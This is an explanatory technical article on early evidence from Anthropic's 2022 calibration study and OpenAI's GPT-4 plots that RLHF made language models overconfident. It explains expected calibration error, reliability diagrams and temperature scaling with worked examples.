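# Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that RLHF made language models overconfident

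## What calibration is and how it is measured in a language model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave to their answers did not match how often those answers were right. Adjusting a single setting, called temperature, largely fixed the mismatch. In March 2023, OpenAI published two plots of its model GPT-4 on part of a multiple-choice test. The model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before the later stages of training, but the match was clearly worse afterward.

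### From base model to policy

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The result, called the base model, continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which is all the training after pre-training, teaches it to do both.

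Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the part of post-training that matters most here. Anthropic's 2022 experiment used the recipe of Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts with people. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. (In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one.) A second model, the preference model or reward model, then learned to score responses so that the preferred one in each pair came out higher. The difference between two scores converts into a predicted probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

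$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The preference model scores each finished response, and the learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

Left alone, this process can go wrong, because the policy may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. That is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for the usual remedy, a penalty on drifting away from a reference model. In Bai and colleagues' version the reference is the policy's own starting point:

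$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, and Bai and colleagues set it very low, at 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in score raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

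Many laboratories use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, before reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues instead used a lighter step called context distillation, which they likened to simple prompting. A before-and-after comparison of their models therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning than one that covers all of post-training.

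### Answer probability and stated confidence

Most of the early evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, especially MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions, taken from practice exams and similar sources, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options. Their method of testing a model has become standard. The prompt contains the question and the options labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

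Suppose those four probabilities are 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing each by their sum, 0.96, gives a distribution over the four options. The model's answer probability for B is its share of this distribution, about 0.63.

This measurement works only if the prompt lists the possible answers. If a model must write out the name of the first US president, its probability is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings, so no single probability represents its confidence that the answer is Washington. Lettered options avoid this problem because each answer is a single token.

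A user can also ask a model how sure it is, and the model might write "90%". This is its stated confidence. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the answer probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. On a set of science exam questions, the probabilities of the model then behind ChatGPT had a calibration error of 0.256, where zero is perfect. When the same model listed four guesses and wrote a probability beside each, the error of its best guess fell to 0.065. (OpenAI did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed.) On the same questions, however, Anthropic's Claude 1 did slightly worse when it stated a confidence for a single guess, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216 for its answer probabilities.

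The Anthropic and OpenAI results both concern the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. A person chatting with an assistant sees only its words, and findings about the probabilities may not hold for the confidence those words express.

### Calibration plots and expected calibration error

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

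$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Take all the answers given with 80% confidence, and 80% of them should be right. If fewer are, the model is overconfident at that level. The definition applies to groups of answers. A single answer given at 80% is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows anything much about calibration.

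No finite test can check the definition exactly, because almost no two answers have the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A calibration plot, which Guo and colleagues call a reliability diagram, shows confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. When the plot counts only the model's chosen answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The usual plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may come from only a few questions.

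Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the plot down to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each of the $M$ bins, one takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence and weights it by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. It gets 40 of the first group right and 30 of the second. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.80, which leaves a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. The second has an accuracy of 0.60 and no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. If the model had instead got all 50 of its 90% answers right, the gap and the ECE would be the same, but the model would be underconfident. A rise in ECE after training is therefore consistent with overconfidence but cannot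 establish it without the calibration plot, or at least the sign of the gaps, which shows whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

ECE also depends on choices that papers often mention only in an appendix, if at all, such as how to draw the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Large classifiers tend to be very confident, so nearly all their predictions land in the top one or two bins, and those bins determine the result. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that errors in opposite directions also cancel inside a bin. If half of a bin's predictions have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 88% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its gap is zero. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions,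 which makes the bins narrower where predictions are concentrated.

Chance also inflates ECE. A bin of 25 answers with a true accuracy of 80% will miss that figure by about six percentage points on average by chance, and because ECE ignores whether a miss is high or low, these misses add up instead of cancelling. On a small test, a small measured ECE is therefore hard to distinguish from a true error of zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and that equal-count bins come closer to the true error.

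Measured calibration also depends on which predictions are counted. Top-choice measurement uses only the option the model ranked first on each question. All-choice measurement uses every option, so a four-option question contributes four predictions. Nixon and colleagues argue for counting them all because a physician may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease. The two methods can give quite different figures for the same model. Suppose a model always assigns 0.85 to its top option and 0.05 to each of the other three, and the top option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Its top-choice error is 0.15. Its all-choice error is half that, 0.075, because a quarter of the predictions are off by 0.15 and three quarters by 0.05.

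The plot changes too. When it includes all the options, this overconfident model has a point below the diagonal at the right and another above it at the left, because the options it gave a 5% chance are right more often than that. The curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal. This matters for reading Anthropic's paper, because Kadavath and colleagues drew their charts from all the options but computed ECE from the top choice only, to match the convention elsewhere. Their ECE therefore can't be read off their charts. They note that using only the top choice makes the ECE larger.

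### Calibration against discrimination

A well calibrated model can still be useless. Tian and colleagues note in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, because it is right half the time. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

That system lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The model in the worked example, with 40 right answers out of 50 at 90% confidence and 30 out of 50 at 60%, has an AUROC of only about 0.62. Relabelling every "90%" as "80%" would lower its ECE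 from 0.05 to zero but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the answers would keep the same ranking.

Some measures, such as the Brier score, combine calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. Relabelling the example lowers its Brier score only from 0.205 to 0.200, because the main problem with that model's confidence is weak discrimination, which recalibration cannot fix.

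### Temperature scaling

Relabelling of this kind has a standard form. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per option. Temperature scaling divides all of them by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities, which comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

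Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $T = 2$, the probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 are replaced by their square roots, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and then divided by the sum of those roots, 1.6, which gives about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. This distribution is flatter. Any positive $T$ keeps the options in the same order, so the model gives the same answers and its accuracy cannot change. When there are more than two options, the ranking of questions by confidence can change a little, so AUROC may shift slightly. As $T$ grows, the options approach equal probability, and as it shrinks towards zero, the top option's probability approaches 1.

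Physicists had long used the formula in statistical mechanics, and researchers had used it to compress large neural networks into smaller ones, but Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration. They chose the $T$ that gave the correct labels in held-out data the highest likelihood, and left the network unchanged. On one 110-layer image classifier, adjusting this single number cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The method did better than more elaborate ones on most of their image datasets and about as well on text.

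They also tried a separate multiplier for each category, and the multipliers came out nearly identical. The miscalibration in those networks was therefore mostly a uniform overconfidence, which dividing by one number could correct. Language models might not behave the same way. A single temperature above 1 makes a model less confident about everything, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry. A temperature fitted on one test may also work poorly on another. Checking whether one temperature works across several tests therefore helps identify how training has damaged calibration.

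### Base models as of mid-2022

Early evidence suggested that language models were poorly calibrated. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each MMLU subject. With no worked examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points. With a few examples, the largest gap was 14 points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since the smallest subjects have only about 100 test questions, which makes their measured accuracy uncertain by about five points either way, but noise does not explain a 24-point gap. In one example, GPT-3 answered with 97.5% confidence that human somatic cells contain 23 chromosomes, which is the number of pairs.

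Calibration looked better by December 2021. DeepMind's Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, scored 60% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) described its predictions on the test as calibrated. The evidence is one small plot in an appendix, with a point for each subject instead of each confidence bin. Such a plot can hide miscalibration within a subject. If a model gets 70% of history questions right, and gives half of them 90% confidence and half 50% regardless of whether its answers are correct, its average confidence is also 70%, so its point lies exactly on the diagonal. Still, GPT-3 did badly on the same kind of plot, so the improvement was real. In 2022 the BIG-bench project, a large shared collection of tests for language models, also found that calibration improved with model size, according to a summary by Kadavath and colleagues.

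In Anthropic's study, the most thorough of the group, Kadavath and colleagues gave base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters all of the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, along with MMLU and three other tests. These included TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and LogiQA, which was hard for all the models. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the largest models' calibration curves ran close to the diagonal on all of these tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and adding five example questions to the prompt improved it further. Across the BIG-bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy, so easy questions alone don't explain the models' good calibration.

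Size alone cannot explain the contrast with GPT-3, which had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable, because the GPT-3 figures are averages for each subject, while Anthropic's come from predictions binned by probability.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its answer in full. It also worsened when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, this change sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration on option D much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model gave "none of the above" too little probability. Including twenty examples in the prompt did not fix the problem. Their explanation is that an ordinary question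 only requires comparing concrete options, whereas "none of the above" requires judging whether each option is right on its own.

When the largest model was shown one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, it was again well calibrated on BIG-bench, except at probabilities near 0 or 1, where it was overconfident.

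## Anthropic's 2022 experiment with RLHF models and temperature

Those tests used only base models, which are the subject of nearly the whole paper. Kadavath and colleagues, who posted it on 11 July 2022, covered RLHF in one paragraph and one figure in section 3.3, and called the work a "quick experiment". The same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF policies on every test.

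### How they trained and tested the policies

Kadavath and colleagues started with the same base models that had appeared well calibrated, each pre-trained on 850 billion tokens. They then trained these models to be helpful and harmless, using the same process Bai and colleagues had described in an April 2022 paper. The models in that paper had the same architecture but were pre-trained on only 400 billion tokens, so the calibration test used new policies.

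The recipe has two stages, which affect a model's probabilities differently. In the context distillation stage, Bai and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter base model a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They recorded the model's 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, and trained models to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. Because the models were trained to match a range of probabilities rather than a single token, there is no obvious reason for this stage to make them more confident than the prompted base model.

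Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for concentrating its probability on high-scoring responses. During training, the policy wrote responses of up to 128 tokens to about half a million prompts, 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 from a language model that imitated such prompts. Some set-ups add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the output varied. Bai and colleagues used none, and their penalty for drifting away from the starting point was tiny, so almost nothing in the objective counteracted this concentration.

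Kadavath and colleagues write that the miscalibration did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. They did not test this explanation. The model was rewarded for conversational replies, few of which can have been a single letter from A to D, and they do not explain why this training should also make it more confident in its exam answers.

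Neither the text nor the caption names the three tests or gives the size of the policies. The base models came in four sizes, and the paper's paragraph on the experiment refers first to one policy and then to several. The description of the training as "exactly as in" Bai and colleagues is also ambiguous, because that team trained some policies on a fixed set of about 140,000 comparisons and others in an "online" series, in which they collected new comparisons from the latest policies and retrained roughly every week.

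The charts presumably follow the paper's usual all-choice method, with ten bins that each hold the same number of predictions. A very confident policy makes such a chart lopsided. If the policy assigns nearly all its probability to one of four options, three quarters of the predictions are close to 0 and most of the rest are close to 1. About seven of the ten points then cluster at the left, with few in the middle.

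Kadavath and colleagues describe the result only in words. Calibration appears "very poor" before the temperature adjustment, which "largely" fixes it. They call the adjusted policies "fairly well-calibrated" in the paper's opening summary. They do not say whether the policies were originally overconfident or underconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 flattens every distribution, which would have made an underconfident policy's calibration worse. Since flattening moved the calibration curve towards the diagonal, the original probabilities must have been too extreme, meaning that the policies were overconfident in their preferred answers.

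A model can become overconfident because its confidence rises or because its accuracy falls. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues found that their 12- and 52-billion-parameter policies did better than the corresponding base models on MMLU and nearly every other standard test they tried, though their small models generally lost accuracy. If the new policies behaved the same way, the large ones were at least as accurate as before, and their overconfidence came from increased confidence.

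### What a temperature of 2.5 does to a probability

Suppose a policy gives the four options of a question 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4:

$$0.97^{0.4} \approx 0.988, \qquad 0.01^{0.4} \approx 0.158$$

One term of 0.988 and three of 0.158 add up to 1.463. Dividing each term by that sum gives about 67.5% for the favourite and 10.8% for each of the others. The favourite is now about 6.2 times as probable as each of the others, down from 97 times. The logarithm of the ratio between any two options' probabilities shrinks to 40% of its original value.

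The table shows the effect at other levels of confidence, for a question on which the three remaining options share the rest equally.

| Favourite's probability before | After dividing by T = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 97% | 67.5% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

This is a large correction. The policy has to assign 99.9% to its top answer before the adjusted figure gets near 90%. If the adjusted figures are about right, answers that the policies had assigned 97% were correct only about two-thirds of the time.

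Applying the temperature to the whole vocabulary and then picking out the four letters gives the same result as picking out the letters first, because the temperature acts on the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

### What survived the training

Adjusting the temperature can work only if training has left most of the useful information in place, because a single temperature can't reorder the options or treat one question differently from another. A temperature of 2.5 worked on three tests, which suggests that although the gaps between options were too large, the policies still ranked the options sensibly and still set them further apart on questions they were more likely to get right.

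Good calibration after the temperature adjustment does not by itself prove that an RLHF policy's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a policy that was equally sure of every answer could also be well calibrated. Such a policy would be easy to spot, though, because nearly all the points on its calibration chart would sit at just two levels of confidence. And a single temperature would calibrate it on all three tests only if its accuracy were the same on each. A direct check would compare each policy's AUROC with that of its base model. Kadavath and colleagues computed AUROC for several other experiments in the paper but did not report it for this one.

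The result fits a guess that Bai and colleagues had made about whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on part of the behaviour it already had. They found that during much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point. This is expected while the policy has changed only a little, because the reward grows in proportion to the change and the divergence grows with its square. They suggested treating this stretch of training as focusing the model on existing behaviour. A policy whose answer probabilities only need rescaling looks like an example of such focusing.

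Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. They claim only that the experiment gives some hope that good calibration can survive some forms of fine-tuning.

### The gender-bias precedent

Kadavath and colleagues connect their result to one from the April paper, which Saurav Kadavath and several of his co-authors had also worked on. Bai and colleagues had repeatedly found that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output. This worried them when they used policies to collect new comparisons, because the responses would be less varied. It also worried them when they tested programming ability, so they tried five temperatures for each of their largest models so that the results wouldn't depend on a single setting.

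The test of gender bias shows the effect most clearly. The team first gave the models openings such as "The CEO was a" and looked at the probabilities of gendered words. The policies were less than a tenth as likely as the other models to continue with a gendered word, so any difference between "father" and "mother" would have been mostly noise. The team therefore put the gendered word in the prompt, asking the assistant to complete sentences such as "For work, the woman is a", and measured the probabilities of 76 occupations after each word in 12 matched pairs (mother and father, gal and guy, and so on). The larger models of every kind assigned these occupations a combined probability of 2% to 8%, which was enough for the comparison.

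For each occupation $O$, the score is the average log-ratio of its probability after the female word $g_f$ and after the male word $g_m$ of each pair:

$$B_O = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{P(O \mid g_f)}{P(O \mid g_m)}$$

The model's overall bias score is the average size of $B_O$ over the 76 occupations, ignoring its sign. Zero means no measured bias.

The policies scored higher than the context-distilled models from which reinforcement learning had started. This may not mean that RLHF made them more biased, because the two kinds of model had very strongly correlated scores across occupations, and when Bai and colleagues ran the context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6, those models' overall scores were similar to the policies' scores.

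This happens because running a model at temperature $T$ divides its log-probabilities by $T$, which multiplies the log-ratio in the formula by about $1/T$. (Renormalising shifts it slightly.) If a model makes "nurse" twice as probable after "woman" as after "man", then at a temperature of 0.6 the ratio becomes $2^{1/0.6}$, or about 3.2. The bias score for that occupation rises by two thirds, although the model's associations between gender and work have not changed.

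In one respect, this comparison is better evidence than the calibration test. Kadavath and colleagues say it is with a basic language model, but the reported match at temperature 0.6 is with context-distilled models, so it separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of context distillation, the stage before it. The comparison also involves no right or wrong answers, so the sharpening it detects cannot be a side effect of changes in accuracy.

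The two results are similar in kind but differ in size. A policy that behaves like its starting model at a temperature of 0.6 needs a correction of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while a correction of 2.5 corresponds to an effective temperature of 0.4. In the worked example, a correction of 1.7 would lower 97% to about 84%, while 2.5 lowers it to 67.5%. Any of several factors could account for the difference. The figure of 0.6 was approximate, and the policies came from different base models and faced a different task. The 2.5 also corrects for any miscalibration already in the base models, because it is based on comparing the policies with the truth, whereas the 0.6 is based on comparing them with another model.

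Bai and colleagues also noticed that the policies' bias scores seemed to grow with model size. They attributed this to the amount of training. In their account, RLHF progressively lowers the effective temperature, and they had trained the larger models for longer because those were more robust. If that is right, the temperature of 2.5 is specific to these policies and the amount of training they received, and a developer with another model would have to find a different value.

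The failed prompt is also relevant to multiple-choice exam questions. Bai and colleagues caution that rigid formats suit RLHF policies badly, because a policy may be very unlikely to give any of the valid responses. Suppose a policy is much more likely to begin with "The answer is" than with "B". The four letters may then receive only a small share of its probability, which renormalising scales up to 100%. The resulting answer probabilities describe the policy's behaviour only in the very rare cases where it begins with a letter. Kadavath and colleagues do not report how much probability their policies gave to the letters.

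The April paper also tested RLHF models on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. They predicted the text less well than the model they came from, but showed a wider gap in average log-probability between popular and unpopular answers. Bai and colleagues read the wider gap as a sign that the models were better at telling good answers from bad. However, a lower effective temperature would also tend to widen the gap, without any gain in judgement, because it stretches differences in log-probability.

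### The calibration of the preference model

The April paper also contains a calibration study, which is easy to confuse with this one because both are in a section numbered 3.3. That study measures how well the preference model's scores predict people's choices.

Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of their comparisons for this analysis, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident.

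A well-calibrated preference model could train a poorly calibrated policy because the preference model's probabilities are about which reply a crowdworker will choose, while the policy's are about which answer is correct. The reply people prefer can be far from correct. When Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work, the preference models strongly favoured a fluent one with subtle errors over an honest admission of ignorance. The learning algorithm also trains the policy to increase its score, without requiring its probabilities to be calibrated.

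The preference model's good calibration also deteriorated at high scores, where there was little data. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards those scores. Bai and colleagues gave this as a reason for the online series, whose new comparisons came from policies that already scored well.

### What the paper leaves out

Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE for their base models but report none for the RLHF policies, before or after the temperature adjustment, and their appendices contain no further calibration results for RLHF. The adjustment removed most of the visible error, but the paper does not show whether the remainder was 1 percentage point or 5, or whether the adjusted policies were as well calibrated as the base models.

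"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" doesn't explain how the temperature of 2.5 was chosen. Guo and colleagues had fitted their temperatures on held-out data, but a round number looks more like the result of a coarse search, perhaps by eye. If that search used the same three tests shown in the figure, the charts make the method look somewhat better than it is. The effect is limited, because one temperature can suit all three tests only if they need nearly the same correction. Still, a developer who wants to fit a temperature on one test and use it on another needs to know whether the experiment did the same, and the paper doesn't make this clear.

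The experiment also did not compare policies trained with more and less reinforcement learning. The warning about intensive training is therefore a conjecture, although the pattern in the bias scores partly supports it. Later researchers tested the repair on other models.

Most of the rest of the paper is about free-form answers. Kadavath and colleagues asked base models whether an answer they had just written was true, and trained them to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They do not report either experiment for the RLHF policies, and they did not ask those policies to state a confidence in words or numbers. In their list of limitations, they say they expect such policies to be less well calibrated and that some of their methods may not work as well on them.

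Raising the temperature at which a policy writes would not extend the fix to free text. A higher temperature moves probability from the most likely option to the others. A question with four options has only three others, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has tens of thousands, nearly all of them nonsense in context. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 97% and the other tokens share the remaining 3% equally. At a temperature of 2.5, each of those tokens gains only a little, but there are so many that the right word's probability falls to about 0.6%. The effect is weaker in real vocabularies, where the remainder is less evenly spread, but a policy writing at that temperature would still soon produce gibberish.

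## OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI published two calibration plots with GPT-4 in March 2023, eight months after Anthropic posted its paper. The plots showed one model on the same questions before and after post-training. This was a more direct test of whether the training worsened calibration than Anthropic's figure, which showed RLHF policies before and after a change of temperature. The base model's curve ran close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's curve clearly departed from it.

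The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which is nearly a hundred pages long, shows the plots in one figure and discusses them in two sentences in its Limitations section.

### What the plots show

The questions come from a subset of MMLU. For each one, OpenAI took the model's log-probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D. (A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.105 corresponds to 90%.) This is all-choice measurement, so every option counts as a separate prediction, which is correct if that option is the right answer. OpenAI grouped the predictions into bins by confidence and plotted the share that were correct in each bin, with the base model on the left and the post-trained model on the right.

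The base model's accuracy closely matches its confidence across the whole scale. In the post-trained model's plot, the bins between roughly 10% and 40% are still fairly near the diagonal, but those between roughly 60% and 90% are well below it. Options that the post-trained model rated as probably right were right much less often than its probabilities implied, so it was overconfident.

Sharpening the probabilities on every question by the same amount would produce a plot of much the same shape, so the shape doesn't show that post-training spoiled the high probabilities and left the moderate ones alone. Suppose we sharpen a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities by the amount that a temperature of 2.5 would undo, using Anthropic's figure for its own policies only as an illustration. How often an option is then right depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability among the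 other three options. The table gives the two extremes.

| Probability after sharpening | Chance of being right if one rival has all the rest | Chance of being right if three rivals share the rest equally |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 23% |
| 40% | 46% | 31% |
| 80% | 64% | 47% |

An option given 80% is always right much less than 80% of the time. An option given 40% can be right either more or less often than that, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel within its bin. The curve has to cross the diagonal somewhere between 25% and 50%, and near the crossing it looks well calibrated even though nearly every individual probability is distorted. The contrast between the two stretches of OpenAI's plot is therefore no reason to think that training left the moderate probabilities undistorted.

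The part of the post-trained model's plot that looks worst may also have the least data. OpenAI doesn't give the number of predictions in each bin, and a very confident model makes few predictions in the middle of the scale. Chance could move a single sparse bin a long way, but it doesn't explain well why several neighbouring bins all miss in the same direction when the base model's bins, on the same questions, do not.

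Only one option can have more than half of the probability, so every prediction above 50% is the model's top choice. With the same bins, the right half of a plot of all choices is therefore identical to the right half of a plot of top choices. This makes OpenAI's plot easier to compare with results such as those in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which used only the probability of the selected answer. On official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers from its predecessor GPT-3.5 with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

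The three-point gap is small, but it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result. It comes from different questions and from the very top of the scale, while the large gaps in OpenAI's plot are lower down. A model can also be much better calibrated than its predecessor and still be worse calibrated than its own base model.

### How OpenAI worded the result

OpenAI's descriptions of the plots differ slightly. *GPT-4*, the page that announced the model, calls the base model "highly calibrated" and says calibration is reduced "through our current post-training process". The later text of the technical report says "after the post-training process" instead, and the caption adds that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

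"Through" makes the training the cause, while "after" strictly gives only the order of events, although the caption makes clear that OpenAI meant a cause. Dropping "current" matters more. The launch page describes a side effect of one training process at one time, which a different process might avoid, but without "current" the sentence reads more like a fact about post-training in general. Researchers have kept citing it in that broader form, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) did when discussing the harm done by instruction tuning and RLHF.

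"Significantly" seems to be meant in its everyday sense, since OpenAI reports no statistical test.

The horizontal axis of the plots shows the probabilities of GPT-4's answers, not confidence the model stated. A reader could easily suppose that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was, because the sentence just before the discussion of the plots is about what the model writes. There, OpenAI writes that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and doesn't take care to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake.

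OpenAI does not name RLHF as the cause in any of these sentences, and the plots compare the model before and after all of post-training. Attributing the change to RLHF is still natural, because OpenAI says elsewhere on the launch page that it fine-tuned the model with RLHF.

### Why the same overconfidence gives a smaller all-choice error

The two ways of counting predictions give the same plot above 50% but different ECEs, because the ECE averages over all predictions and all-choice measurement adds three more for every question. The difference in ECE is largest for the kind of model that post-training seems to produce.

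Take an imaginary model that puts all its probability on one option of every question and is right 86% of the time, which is about what GPT-4 scored on MMLU as a whole. Counting only its top choices, confidence is 1, accuracy is 0.86 and the ECE is 0.14. Counting every option, a quarter of the predictions have that same gap of 0.14. The other three quarters are options that the model gave a probability of zero. In 14% of questions, one of those three options is right, so each has on average a chance of 0.14/3, or about 0.047, of being right. The total is

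$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.14 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times \tfrac{0.14}{3} = 0.035 + 0.035 = 0.07.$$

The two halves would be equal for any model. Each question has one right answer, and its four probabilities add up to 1, so across all options the average accuracy and the average confidence are both exactly 25%. Any excess probability a model gives to the options it rates most likely must come from the others. The resulting rise above the diagonal is harder to see on the plot than the fall below it, because it is spread over many more predictions.

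For a model that gives its top choices too much probability by an average of $g$, on questions with $K$ options, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{top}} = g, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \frac{2g}{K}.$$

This holds as long as each bin contains either only favourites, with probabilities that are too high, or only other options, with probabilities that are too low. With four options, the all-choice error is half the top-choice error. With ten, it is a fifth, so the imaginary model's top-choice error of 0.14 would give an all-choice error of 0.028.

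A model that is right 86% of the time can't be overconfident in its answers by more than 0.14 on average, because no probability exceeds 1. The imaginary model reaches that limit with an all-choice error of only 0.07, since it is completely certain of every answer. Its ECE therefore has to be read together with its accuracy and the number of options.

ECE values from different papers can therefore be compared directly only if the papers counted the same predictions. According to OpenAI's caption, the plots include each of the four choices, but OpenAI doesn't give a formula for ECE or use the terms top-choice and all-choice. An ECE computed from the plotted bins would be an all-choice figure. Comparing it with the top-choice figures that Kadavath and colleagues gave for their base models could make GPT-4 look about twice as well calibrated as it was by their standard.

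Some later work avoids the problem by reporting more than one measure. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports both a confidence error, which counts only the chosen answer, and a classwise error. A classwise error is usually computed separately for each answer letter and then averaged over the four. It is close to an all-choice error but can be larger. For example, if a model gives A too much probability and D too little, by the same amount and at the same level of confidence, the two errors cancel within a bin when all the letters are pooled, but both count in the classwise error.

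### Accuracy stayed the same on exams

OpenAI doesn't give either model's accuracy on the MMLU subset, so the plots alone don't show whether falling accuracy contributed to the overconfidence. The technical report does give both models' average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams, which were 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model after RLHF.

If the same was true of the MMLU subset, the post-trained model was about as accurate there as the base model, and its calibration got worse almost entirely because it gave its top answers too much probability.

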